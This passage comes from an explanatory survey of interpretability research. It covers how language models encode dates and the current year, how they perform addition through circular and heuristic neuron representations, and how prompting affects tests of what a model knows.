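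The heads also responded, though less strongly, when the prompt replaced "In 2004" with "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", so they don't respond only to digits. They did not stand out in tasks with numbers but no dates, such as reading Roman numerals.

In a final experiment, Park and colleagues took a head's output from prompts that the model answered correctly for a given year. They added this output, at up to six times its strength, to a prompt for which the model had the year wrong. In one case the answer changed from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, who was Russia's president from 2008 to 2012. Some information about the year can apparently carry over from one question to another. This is compatible with Niwa and colleagues' result, because their generic shift also had a small effect in three of the four models, and Park and colleagues amplified the signal.

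### The same fact at many dates

A model can name the right president in two different years and still be wrong about other years in the same period. Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues (2025), in *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, tested for this by keeping the answer the same and changing the date. A model should give "Barack Obama" a higher probability after "In 2011, who was the president of the USA?" than after the same question about 1998. Their dataset, TimeStress, has 2,003 well-known facts, with an average of 11 correct and 74 incorrect dates per fact. Some dates are just a year, while others add the month or the day.

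The five best of the 18 models picked the correct date in 72 to 83 percent of comparisons. On average across all the models, an answer's probability was highest for dates when it was true and fell gradually for earlier and later dates. But the best model, the chat version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, got every comparison right for only 6 percent of facts. For most of the others, the figure was 2 percent or less.

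That second measure is very strict. If the dates divide evenly between years, months and days, each fact involves roughly 270 comparisons. A model that got each comparison right with 99 percent probability, independently of the others, would get every comparison right for only about 7 percent of facts.

The pattern of errors is more informative. Ammar Khodja and colleagues took facts for which a model chose the correct date in at least 95 percent of comparisons and measured how far its remaining errors were from the true period. Nine percent of the wrongly chosen dates were at least three times the length of the period away from its midpoint. For Obama's eight years in office, that means before 1989 or after 2037. Someone who knew roughly when Obama was president, and was unsure only of when his term began or ended, would make errors much closer to those dates.

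Adding detail to a date also caused errors. Among the five leading models, models that were perfect on a fact with one kind of date were not perfect with another kind 38 percent of the time. For example, a model might place a president correctly in every year but make mistakes when the question also gave the month. A model that stored each term of office with a start and an end would answer both consistently. The models seem instead to store many separate associations between names and dates, which mostly agree. Post-training seems to make these associations more consistent. The chat version of Llama 3.1 70B was perfect on about nine times as many facts as the base model.

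### The current year, from grammar and from a direct question

To name today's president, a model also needs the current year, which questions seldom include. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, August 2026) compared two ways of finding out which year a model treats as the present.

The first uses verb tense. After "In 1960 there", the next word is likely to be "was", and after "In 2040 there" it is likely to be "will". The researchers tried every year from 1950 to 2050 and took the first one for which "is", "are" and "will" together were more probable than "was" and "were". Across 13 base models, this year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average. An earlier method, which finds the month whose version of a set of documents the model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years. For Llama 3.1 8B, whose training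 data ends in December 2023, the tense test gives 2022 and the earlier method gives May 2019.

Eight of the 13 estimates were too early and one was too late. This is likely because people write about a year in the future tense before it arrives and in the past tense for decades afterwards. Training data that ends in 2023 includes only the beginning of the past-tense writing about 2022.

Matching verb tense to the year does not require much of a concept of the present, since a table of years and verb tenses would do about as well. OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data, was trained in two stages on different text. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted which verbs followed "In [year] there" in samples of each stage's text. By these counts, the current year was 2020 in the first stage and 2024 in the second. The two models they tested shifted in the same direction, from 2021 and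 2022 after the first stage to 2023 and 2024 after the second.

They also found a single direction in the larger model's activations that affects which tense it predicts. When they replaced the activations along this direction at the last token of the year with those from a prompt about another year, the predicted tense changed to match. In the early layers, this worked even when the replacement came from a number such as 1789 being used in a sum. The model seems to use this direction to sort numbers that look like years into past and future, whether or not the text uses them as dates.

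The second method is to ask the model what year it is, using ten prompts such as "Current year:" or a request for a story that begins with the year. The smaller OLMo 2 base model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After post-training on example answers, it answered 2023 every time. To find out why, the researchers repeated the post-training with altered examples. When they removed every example containing a number of 1,000 or more, the model consistently answered 2021. When they added 200 to every year in the examples, it answered 2223. Learning to follow instructions had made the answers consistent, while the years in the examples determined which year the model gave.

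The two methods give similar years until someone tries to change the year. Developers often state the date in the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation. Van Adrichem and colleagues wrote "The current year is" followed by each of 351 years from 1900 to 2250. A version of the smaller OLMo 2 model trained on such prompts then gave the year in the prompt 94.6 percent of the time. The year from the tense test matched the prompt in only 1.7 percent of cases and always fell between 2019 and 2030. If the prompt gave the year as 1988, the model would do the same when asked, but would still continue "In 2005 there" with a past-tense verb.

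Changing the model's parameters separated the stated year from the tense-based year even more clearly. An edit aimed at the stated year moved it exactly to each of eight target years, while the tense-based year stayed between 2020 and 2023. An edit aimed at the tenses moved the tense-based year to within six years of every target, while the stated year stayed at 2022 or 2023. If the model used one stored value for the current year in both tasks, either edit should have changed both results. Instead, the model has two separate things that people would call knowing what year it is: a link between years and verb tenses, learned from ordinary sentences, and an answer to a question, learned mainly from examples in post-training.

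An ideal predictor would use the current year stated in a text to predict the tense of its verbs. In a text that begins by saying it is 1988, sentences about 2005 will be in the future tense, and a model that predicts the past tense will have a higher loss on them. But very few sentences depend on the stated year in this way. In most writing, "In 2005 there" continues with "was" whatever the first line of the document says, so training probably does little to make a small model learn the connection.

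The gap between stating the year and using tenses that match it varies between models. When the system prompt gave the year, Qwen3.5-27B and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B both stated it correctly every time, but the 27B model's tenses matched it in 53.3 percent of cases and the 9B model's in 1.1 percent. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, the year implied by the tenses matched the prompt more often than the stated year did, at 39.9 percent against 23.1 percent. Larger models may make the connection more often, but size alone does not explain the differences.

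Questions about office-holders could provide a third estimate of the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked OLMo 2 for 18 facts that change regularly, such as the most recently inaugurated US president and the latest host of the Olympics. The base models gave an answer that was current in 2023 for only 4 percent of prompts, and one that was correct in an earlier year for 81 percent. After post-training, the models declined to answer more than half the time. The base models' older answers look like averaging again, since articles from every period describe the president of the time as the most recent. The same base models had put the present at 2023 or 2024 in the tense test, but they did not use that year to select a president. Names can still reveal what text a model was trained on. For example, a model meant to have no information from after 1930 had information about Franklin Roosevelt's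 presidency, which began in 1933.

### Reading dates and places from activations

Researchers had already found directions for time inside language models. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran tens of thousands of names through the base versions of Llama 2. They trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places such as the Caspian Sea, the year in which people such as Cleopatra died, and the dates of songs, films, books and news headlines. For the largest model, the probes had an R² of 0.91 for places around the world, 0.84 for years of death and 0.75 for headlines. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better. The lowest R² was 0.36, for places within New York City.

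Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that their map could look good even if the activations contained only a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. The probe could learn each country's latitude and longitude from its training examples and then put every city in the middle of the right country. To test for this, they left whole countries out of the probe's training. The probe then tended to place those countries in the right direction but at the wrong location. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model itself represents geography.

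They also tested whether the model uses such information. In Llama 2 7B they found a single neuron whose activity followed the release dates of songs, books and films. They gave the model the title and creator of a famous work, followed by "was written in 19", and fixed the neuron's activity at different values. The predicted decade changed with the neuron's activity for each of the three works they tried.

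In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) argues that accurate probes are much weaker evidence than they seem. He repeated the analysis with static word vectors, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. No network processes the name, and the vector for "Abraham Lincoln" is the average of the vectors for "Abraham" and "Lincoln". He also tried static vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, which can distinguish people or places with the same name. The table shows the results for the names that have an entry vector, with errors given as medians.

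| Source of the numbers | Latitude, R² | Error for places | Year of death, R² | Error for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (GloVe) | 0.48 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| Wikipedia entry vectors | 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.77 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 years |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.89 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

The entry vectors did about as well as Llama 2 on years of death, though they had the advantage of starting from the correct person. The high R² is weak evidence of precise dating, because the deaths span nearly 3,000 years and knowing only the right century would give an R² of almost 1. Within a century, none of the methods could usefully order people by year of death. For places, Llama 2 did clearly better than the entry vectors, with a much smaller typical error and somewhat better ordering within countries.

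Barenholtz also tried leaving out larger parts of the timeline. Gurnee and Tegmark had removed one century at a time, which hardly affected their results, but the probe still had examples from the centuries on both sides. When Barenholtz removed a fifth of the people, all from a single stretch of history, R² fell to 0.19 for Llama 2 and 0.11 for Pythia. For the static word vectors he tested, it was below zero, which is worse than always guessing the average. The language models may therefore have something slightly more like a timeline than the word vectors do.

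A typical error of 84 years is far too large to separate Clinton's presidency from Bush's. Models of about the same size can name the right team or office for a particular year, as Niwa and colleagues' experiments required, so they must have more precise information in some other form. That information is more likely to be in the states specific to one subject at one date than in a general timeline.

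Barenholtz does not claim that language models have no model of the world, only that successful probes cannot establish it. There is also a mathematical explanation for why word associations contain a timeline in the first place. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the observation that texts mention nearby years together more often than distant ones. To a good approximation, only the gap between the two years matters:

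log [P(i and j together) / (P(i) × P(j))] ≈ C(gap between i and j)

Here P(i) is how often year i appears, and C is a function that falls as the gap between years grows. Word-vector methods compress a table of such values into a few numbers per word. Karkada and colleagues proved that when the table depends only on the gap, those numbers follow waves along the timeline. The slowest wave runs from one extreme at the earliest year to the other at the latest, so it gives a rough date. Faster waves add detail, and a linear probe can combine the waves to estimate the year. For months, which repeat, the two slowest waves form a circle. The researchers found the predicted shapes in simple word vectors and in the activations of large language models.

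They then removed every sentence that mentioned two months together. The circle remained, because many other words vary with the season. If "snow" appears near both January and February, their vectors will be similar even if no sentence contains both. In the same way, a word such as "dial-up" can make the vectors for the late 1990s similar even if no text lists the years in order. Associations between words can therefore carry information about the world. They have this structure because a latent variable, the date, affects so many words at once, and a model can learn the order of the years from them.

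## Arithmetic and number sequences

A model can learn the order of the years from associations between words, but to work out a sum that appears nowhere in its training text, it needs a method of adding. Researchers have argued since 2020 about whether language models have one.

### GPT-3's sums

In 2020 OpenAI gave GPT-3 some solved problems, such as "Q: What is 48 plus 76? A: 124.", followed by a new one. GPT-3 correctly added all pairs of numbers with up to two digits, 80 percent with up to three, about a quarter with four, and about a tenth with five. A version with 13 billion parameters instead of 175 billion solved half of the two-digit sums and fewer than a tenth of the longer ones.

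To check whether GPT-3 had memorised the answers, OpenAI searched the training text for 2,000 of the three-digit sums, written either as "347 + 285 =" or as "347 plus 285", and found 17. The search would have missed sums set out in columns or tables, but these could hardly account for 80 percent of the answers. GPT-3's wrong answers also looked like mistakes in a calculation, since it often failed to carry a 1. But it was much worse at adding five-digit numbers than two-digit ones, whereas a person who knows how to carry does nearly as well on both.

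People also disagreed about what the solved examples in the prompt did. With one example instead of many, GPT-3's accuracy on three-digit sums fell from 80 to 66 percent. Some readers concluded that the model was working out addition from the prompt, and so could learn any formal system that way. Others thought it had learned to add in training and the examples only made the task clear. One sceptic suggested testing it on made-up operations, since a model that learns addition from the prompt should learn those about as well.

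For addition, later evidence favours the second explanation. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) gave four base models sums with no examples in the prompt. They found neurons that produce the answers, and in the one model whose training they could follow, many of these neurons already did so early in training.

Much smaller models can now add two-digit numbers, as GPT-3 could. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three base models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, each preceded by a short instruction. GPT-J, from 2021, got 80.5 percent right and Pythia-6.9B got 77.2 percent. Llama 3.1 8B, which has less than a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters, got 98 percent. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used sums of three ten-digit numbers to study the errors of Qwen3-4B, a post-trained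 model from 2025. Post-trained models can also write out the steps or run a program, so the addition experiments below make the model answer immediately.

### Adding on several clocks

Kantamneni and Tegmark found that all three models represent a number partly by its position on several circles, like the hand on a clock face. On a circle with period 10, the hand makes a full turn every ten numbers, so 6, 36 and 96 share a position. The models use periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, plus a straight line along which larger numbers lie further out. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, so the researchers write

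helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), …, cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

where C is a fixed matrix that places these nine values in the network's activations.

On a clock, adding two numbers means adding their turns and ignoring any complete ones. For 36 + 59, this gives:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Total, without full turns | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | the answer is odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | it is a multiple of 5 |
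| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | it is 95 |

The last row would be enough if the network could read it exactly. But neighbouring numbers on that circle are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a small error turns 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle with period 10, they are 36 degrees apart, so the last digit is easier to read. If the circle with period 100 narrows the answer to between 91 and 99, a last digit of 5 leaves only 95.

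In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token of the prompt. Feed-forward networks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into a score for each possible answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the first part of this account by running GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and replacing the activations at that number with the values the helix formula gives for the right one. This raised the score of the right answer 86 percent as much as copying in GPT-J's actual activations for the right number did. A formula that used powers of the number instead of circles raised it 37 percent as much.

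They did not find out how the feed-forward networks combine the two helices. One possibility is the trigonometric formula cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, but they could not isolate that step. The helix fits some other tasks less well, including division and multiplication by 1.5, so the models probably represent numbers in other ways too.

### Many narrow rules

Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models and found no single procedure for adding, which sounds incompatible with the conclusion above. For each of the four arithmetic operations, about 200 neurons per layer in the upper half of Llama 3 8B do most of the computation, and most of these respond to one simple pattern. In the problem 226 − 68, for example, one neuron is active because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the score of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when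 the first number is even, or when the answer has a certain remainder after division. No single neuron identifies 158, but more of them raise its score than that of any other number. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics".

They could match 91 percent of the important neurons to such a pattern. When they switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 percent, and it fell less on other problems. The model still solved most of the problems that fit the pattern because neurons for several other patterns also supported the right answer. Its ordinary mistakes came from slightly weaker support for the right answer. The problems it got wrong had no fewer relevant neurons than the ones it got right.

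Pythia's developers published copies of the model from many points in training, so Nikankin and colleagues could check whether it had used a different method earlier, and they found none. At the first point they examined, after 23,000 of 143,000 training steps, the model already depended on rules of this kind, and it gradually added more. This fits the earlier calculation that shortcuts reduce what a model gains by learning the full method. Each narrow rule lowers the loss a little on its own, so training can add them one at a time.

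### Rough size and last digit

Researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a post-trained model, adds 36 + 59 and found two parallel paths. One path works with approximate sizes, combining "about 36" with "about 60" to get "about 92". The other works only with last digits, combining "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to get "ends in 5", as if from a memorised table of one-digit sums. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

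When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. It could have learned that explanation from the many people who have written it down. It learned to produce the answer because training rewarded correct predictions, however it reached them. Nothing in training requires the explanation to match the method the model uses, so we can't find out how a model adds by asking it.

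The part of the network that combines 6 and 9 is also active in text that contains no written sum, such as a reference to an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the next token is the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. Claude predicts 1995, and the last-digit feature for 6 and 9 is active when it does. When the researchers replaced that feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, as expected if the model calculates the year. Claude presumably saw some of these references in training, but the intervention is evidence that it was not simply recalling this one. Learning to add therefore helps a model predict reference lists, timetables and accounts as well as arithmetic exercises.

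### How the accounts fit together

Circles, narrow rules and parallel paths could be three descriptions of one mechanism. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) supports this with evidence from 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern, as Nikankin and colleagues would expect. But the neurons also fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes its output onto the circle with the same period. For 18 + 4, each neuron with period 10 pushes in some direction on its circle, and their combined output points to 2, the last digit of 22. The other groups do the same on their own circles.

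Two of the 28 neurons deal only with whether numbers are odd or even. Switching them off shifted probability from the right answer to neighbouring numbers, as if the model had lost some precision but kept the answer's rough size. Switching off all 28 reduced accuracy on sums from 95 to 24 percent. Keeping these 28 and switching off every other neuron in the layer's feed-forward network left accuracy at 86 percent. A neuron that looks like a narrow rule on its own can therefore be part of a more orderly calculation.

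Language models seem to use some of the same neurons for differently worded arithmetic problems. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) wrote the same calculations as plain sums, Python code and word problems, and found a shared core of neurons in three Llama 3 base models. When a model solved a problem in one form but not another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the errors in addition and subtraction. The researchers conclude that the model fails because the shared neurons are in the wrong state, not because it uses different neurons for each form. But the copied activations may already contain the answer, so the repair doesn't show what went wrong earlier in the failed run.

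The account based on circles does not fully apply to every newer model. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of the activations that controls the answer in Gemma 4 12B, a post-trained Google model. The directions that best matched the circles accounted for 23 percent of the effect, compared with 84 percent in Llama 3.1 8B.

Gemma also writes numbers one digit at a time, whereas Llama 3 writes any number up to 999 as a single token. Like the small networks that stored information for later tokens, Gemma stores information about later digits while writing the current one. Juan and colleagues found this by separating the directions that affect the choice of the current digit from those that do not, and copying only the second kind between runs whose answers began with the same digit, such as 52 and 57. The model still wrote the 5, but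 in 77.6 percent of cases its next digit changed to match the other run.

### What ordinary text teaches about numbers

Circles in the activations are not enough to show that a model has learned anything about arithmetic. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, counted how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in web text. Even these counts rise and fall with periods of 2, 5 and 10, presumably because people favour round numbers. An LSTM, an older kind of network, had a stronger periodic pattern in its number vectors than a transformer trained on the same text. But a linear probe predicted a number's last digit no better than chance from the LSTM's vectors. It scored 85 on the transformer's vectors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

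To find out where the transformer had learned this, Fu and colleagues retrained it on altered text:

| Training text | Score for the last digit |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85 |
| At most eight numbers in each passage | 77 |
| At most one number in each passage | 45 |
| Numbers exchanged with those of another passage | 29 |
| Each number replaced at random, with the same overall frequencies | about 0 |

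The periodic pattern remained after all these changes, but the last digit did not always stay readable. The transformer had learned the last digit partly from the words around a number and partly from other numbers nearby. Very little web text consists of sums, so the transformer learned this piece of arithmetic mostly from other uses of numbers.

Networks trained only on sums did not always learn the same structure. When every number fitted into one token, the number vectors depended on the random starting point and the training method, and one network never learned to solve new sums. When Fu and colleagues used numbers of up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens, every network learned vectors from which a probe could read the last digit almost perfectly. With split numbers, each output token is a sum with any thousands removed, so the network has to learn addition that wraps around,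 as on a clock. The tokenizer can therefore influence which method a network learns.

### Why carrying goes wrong

Unlike someone using the school method, a language model normally writes the leftmost digit first, so it has to work out the carry from columns it has not yet answered. Wen and colleagues describe this with a quantity they call the carry potential:

carry potential = (total of the next column to the right) / 10 + (total of the column after that) / 100 + …

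In 347 + 285, the tens and units columns each total 12, so the potential for the first digit is 1.2 + 0.12 = 1.32. Its whole part, 1, is the carry, which makes the first digit 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. In 347 + 252, the two columns each total 9, so the potential is 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99, there is no carry, and the answer is 599. But if a network overestimates this potential by just 0.02, it may carry a 1 and begin the answer with 6. The same error would not change the first digit of 347 + 285.

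Qwen3-4B's errors follow this pattern. Its wrong digits are usually off by one, and they are most common where the potential is close to a whole number. In the last layer, activations cluster by the digit the model is about to write. Within each cluster, they are ordered by the carry and shift gradually as the potential rises. The activations for most errors lie in the gaps between clusters.

Wen and colleagues could often recover the right digit from the activations even when the model wrote the wrong one, and they used this to detect and correct errors. Qwen3-4B therefore has most of what it needs for these sums, but it estimates a quantity that the school method calculates exactly. GPT-3's forgotten carries may have had the same cause, though nobody has examined its activations in this way.

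### Copying and counting on

The simplest way to continue a sequence is to copy. Given "7, 3, 9, 7, 3,", a model can find the previous 3 and predict the 9 that followed it. Transformers do this with attention heads called induction heads. An earlier head records at each position which token came before it. The induction head then finds a position whose previous token matches the current one and copies the token there. This method works equally well for names and nonsense because it does not depend on what the tokens mean. Kantamneni and Tegmark cite 2022 research that attributes most in-context learning to induction heads.

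Other attention heads, called successor heads, map an item in a familiar sequence to the next one, such as Monday to Tuesday or 3 to 4. Researchers have found them in models with as few as 31 million parameters. The heads seem to rely on features that represent a number's last digit, much as the circle with period 10 does.

Neither kind of head can continue "4, 7, 10, 13", because the sequence has no repetition to copy and the answer isn't the next whole number. A model has to work out the difference, 3, and add it to the last number. The features Claude uses for addition can help. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 was active in a table of monthly costs that had reached $26,880 and were rising by about $9,000 a month. The next entry was $35,820, and in thousands, 26 + 9 = 35.

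### Months on a circle

Language models represent the months and the days of the week as circles. Karkada and colleagues explained that these circles can come from the way words occur together. A circle of twelve months would be well suited to a question such as "What month is six months after August?", because the model could start at August and make half a turn to February.

Feucht and colleagues found that when Llama 3.1 8B is asked which month is six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February. The neurons it uses for the sum are among the 28 it uses for ordinary addition, and their activity repeats with periods that suit decimal numbers rather than months. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from the question about August into an unrelated sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never named a month.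 Copying activations from 6 + 8 into a question about months made the model answer "February".

The researchers found the circle of months at the word "August" in every part of the network. But at the last token, where the model does the addition, a circle appeared only from about layer 22, several layers after the model had computed the sum. The model therefore doesn't use this circle to add, though it may use it to name the month.

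The two steps also explain some errors. The model correctly answered 82 percent of questions about which month comes up to twelve months after another, and most of its mistakes came when the count went past December. For longer intervals, it often found the sum but not the month. For example, it gave the wrong month for twenty months after October, although 10 + 20 = 30 is an easy sum. When it got such questions wrong, copying the activations into an addition problem still produced the correct sum 63 percent of the time.

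### Keeping track of shuffled objects

Some sequences require a model to track a situation that changes at every step. Suppose three cups stand in the order ABC. Swapping the first two gives BAC, then swapping the last two gives BCA, and swapping the first two again gives CBA. A person would update the order after each swap, but a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot use a new layer for every swap in a long list.

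Researchers at MIT trained language models on problems like this and found that they learned one of two methods. In the first, the network combines neighbouring swaps in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one rearrangement remains. Eight swaps take three rounds, and sixteen take only four.

The other method first works out whether the number of swaps is odd or even. This rules out half the possible orders. Three cups can stand in six orders, for example, but only three of those are possible after an odd number of swaps. The network then finds the right order among the rest by combining swaps, as in the first method. Networks that used the first method from the start tended to learn faster and do better on longer lists. Training a network on a related task beforehand could steer it towards either method. Since these models were trained on swaps, the results show what a transformer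 can learn from such sequences, but not which method a model would learn from ordinary text.

### Choosing between rules

Even a model that calculates perfectly has to decide which rule a sequence follows. After "2, 4, 8", the rule might be to double each number, which gives 16. Or the differences, 2 and then 4, might grow by 2 each time, which gives 14. Both rules fit the three numbers perfectly, so the numbers themselves provide no evidence for one over the other. What remains is how often each kind of sequence occurs:

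P(16) / P(14) = (frequency of "2, 4, 8" as doubling) / (frequency of "2, 4, 8" with differences growing by 2)

Suppose that sequences continuing with 16 are thirty times as common in text as those continuing with 14, because people often write about powers of two. If we ignore all other rules, an ideal predictor gives 16 a probability of 30/31, or 97 percent. Its loss is 0.05 bits when the next number is 16 and 5 bits when it is 14. The better prediction is 16 because of what people usually write, not because mathematics makes it the right answer.

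The surrounding words can change which number is most likely to come next, just as "dial-up" changed the probable year. For example, a text might describe drawing circles on a sheet of paper to divide it into as many regions as possible. One circle makes 2 regions, two make 4, three make 8 and four make 14. A model that understands the description should predict 14, although "2, 4, 8, 16" is far more common. If it predicts 16, it has probably relied on the familiar sequence. If the text gives only "2, 4, 8", correctly predicting 16 is poor evidence that a model worked out any rule, because it could have memorized the sequence.

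### When the right answer is rare

In that example, frequency is a sensible guide because more than one rule fits the numbers. Thomas McCoy and colleagues showed in 2023 that frequency also affected the models of the time on tasks with only one right answer, where it should not matter. They called the effect "embers of autoregression", after the technical name for next-word prediction. They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been moved a fixed number of places in the alphabet. It got 51 percent right when the decoded message was a likely sequence of words, but only 13 percent when it was an unlikely one. GPT-4 was also better at multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, than at the equally simple task of multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31.

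GPT-4 may still have had a method for decoding, since an unreliable method combined with good estimates of how common each word is could produce the same results. Suppose the model's calculation favours the right word over a rival by 4 to 1, but the rival is ten times as common in that position. The combined odds are 4 to 10, so the right word gets a probability of only 29 percent. If the calculation favoured the right word by 1,000 to 1, the probability would be 99 percent. By this reasoning, the effect should shrink as models calculate more reliably, and last longest where the right answer is rarest.

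McCoy and colleagues' later test of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, fits this expectation. The model was much better than GPT-4 at decoding, but its accuracy still ranged from 92 percent for the most likely messages to 47 percent for the least likely. It also tended to write longer reasoning when the answer was unlikely. Since o1 dates from 2024, we can't infer from its scores how large the effect is in 2026's reasoning models.

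## Testing for knowledge through a model's answers and probabilities

GPT-4 may have had a method for decoding messages and still got the unlikely ones wrong. A model can also give a wrong answer because of how someone asked the question, as people who tried GPT-3 soon discovered.

### What one wrong answer proves

In July 2020 the software engineer Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3 who was president of the United States in various years, and published the answers in *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test*. It correctly named Thomas Jefferson for 1801, but it named William Penn for 1700 and Queen Elizabeth I for 1600. It also answered that the sun has one eye and that there are three bonks in a quoit. Lacker concluded that GPT-3 could rarely point out that a question was nonsense or say that it didn't know the answer.

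But the prompt opened with five ordinary questions, each followed by a confident answer. In such a text, the next question usually gets a confident answer too, so a good predictor will supply one. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI rewrote the opening to describe a brilliant AI that answers normal questions and replies "yo be real" to nonsense, and added two examples. GPT-3 then gave that reply to the question about bonks.

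Arram Sabeti extended the experiment in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. GPT-3 flagged 14 of 15 nonsense questions and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. At first it rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?", apparently because every example in the prompt that began with "How" was nonsense. After Sabeti added two sensible "How" questions, GPT-3 answered correctly, and "yo" was no longer among its ten most probable first words.

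Gwern summed up such experiences in *GPT 3* with a maxim: "Sampling Can Prove The Presence Of Knowledge But Not The Absence". A model that answers wrongly might still answer correctly when given another prompt. Gwern attributed most of GPT-3's failures to too little context, a poor prompt, unlucky sampling, or a tokenizer that hides the letters or digits a task depends on. Adding commas to long numbers, for instance, greatly improved its arithmetic. Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis looked for GPT-3's weaknesses by asking questions through AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on a modified version of the model. When Douglas Summers-Stay gave GPT-3 itself the questions that the modified version had failed, it solved half of them.

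A logic task called Web of Lies provides a cleaner comparison. A puzzle might state that Ann lies, that Ben says Ann tells the truth and that Cara says Ben lies, then ask whether Cara tells the truth. In 2022 Suzgun and colleagues gave such puzzles to Google's model PaLM. When PaLM had to answer immediately, every size of the model got about half of them right, no better than chance. When the examples in the prompt worked through the chain one person at a time, the largest version, with its parameters unchanged, got nearly all of them right.

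Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation. *LiveBench* (2024) mentions concerns that tasks from this collection had got into GPT-4's training text, and introduces a harder version with statements that lead to dead ends. But if PaLM had memorised the answers, it should have been able to give them immediately. More likely, it could take each step but could not complete the whole chain before writing its first token. The 50 percent score therefore reflects how well PaLM could answer immediately, and is a very poor guide to whether it could solve the puzzles at all.

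### When the maxim goes too far

Taken literally, the maxim makes it impossible to show that a model doesn't know something, because there is always another prompt to try. It also makes knowledge too easy to show, because almost any model will produce "Bill Clinton" if the prompt asks it to repeat those words. And because a language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, it will produce every possible answer if someone samples for long enough. A claim that a model knows something is testable only if it specifies which prompts count and how many tries the model gets.

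Within such limits, failures are evidence. Suppose that a model that knows a fact reveals it on 60 percent of reasonable prompts, that a model that doesn't know it never gets it right, and that both possibilities are equally likely at the start. These numbers are invented. After five failures on independent prompts, the probability that the model knows the fact is

0.4⁵ / (0.4⁵ + 1) = 0.01.

In practice, prompts often share a flaw. Testing a model on Web of Lies with a hundred prompts that all required an immediate answer would have revealed little more than testing it with one such prompt.

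A model's probabilities can make a failure more informative. Gwern gave GPT-3 examples of parity, the task of deciding whether a string of digits contains an odd or an even number of ones. No matter how many examples the prompt contained, GPT-3 gave the answers 0 and 1 almost exactly equal probability. If it had been close to the right answer and just unlucky in sampling, it should have given that answer at least a slightly higher probability. This is fairly good evidence that GPT-3 couldn't learn parity from those examples and answer in one step, though it might have succeeded by working through the string one digit at a time.

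A model's successes need checking too. GPT-3 also replied "yo be real" when Sabeti asked why Hawaii has so many rainbows, a sensible question that resembled a nonsense example in the prompt. Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones rather than sense from nonsense. To test this, he asked it odd but meaningful questions and let it give an answer, say "I don't know" or say "yo be real". When asked whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand, it treated the question as nonsense. It said it didn't know whether Homer quotes the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. Davis judged that GPT-3 did better than chance but was not reliable; Cammarata's prompt had revealed a real ability, but a narrower one than recognising nonsense.

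### Blanks, probabilities and lists

The simplest test for a stored fact is to have the model fill in a blank in a sentence. LAMA, a collection of such tests from 2019, starts from facts in three parts, such as (Einstein, year of birth, 1879). It uses a sentence template for each kind of fact and leaves the last part blank, as in "Einstein was born in ___". A model passes if its most probable word is the right one. This suits base models because they don't have to follow instructions. But LAMA covers only single-token answers, and a model can fail because the sentence is awkward.

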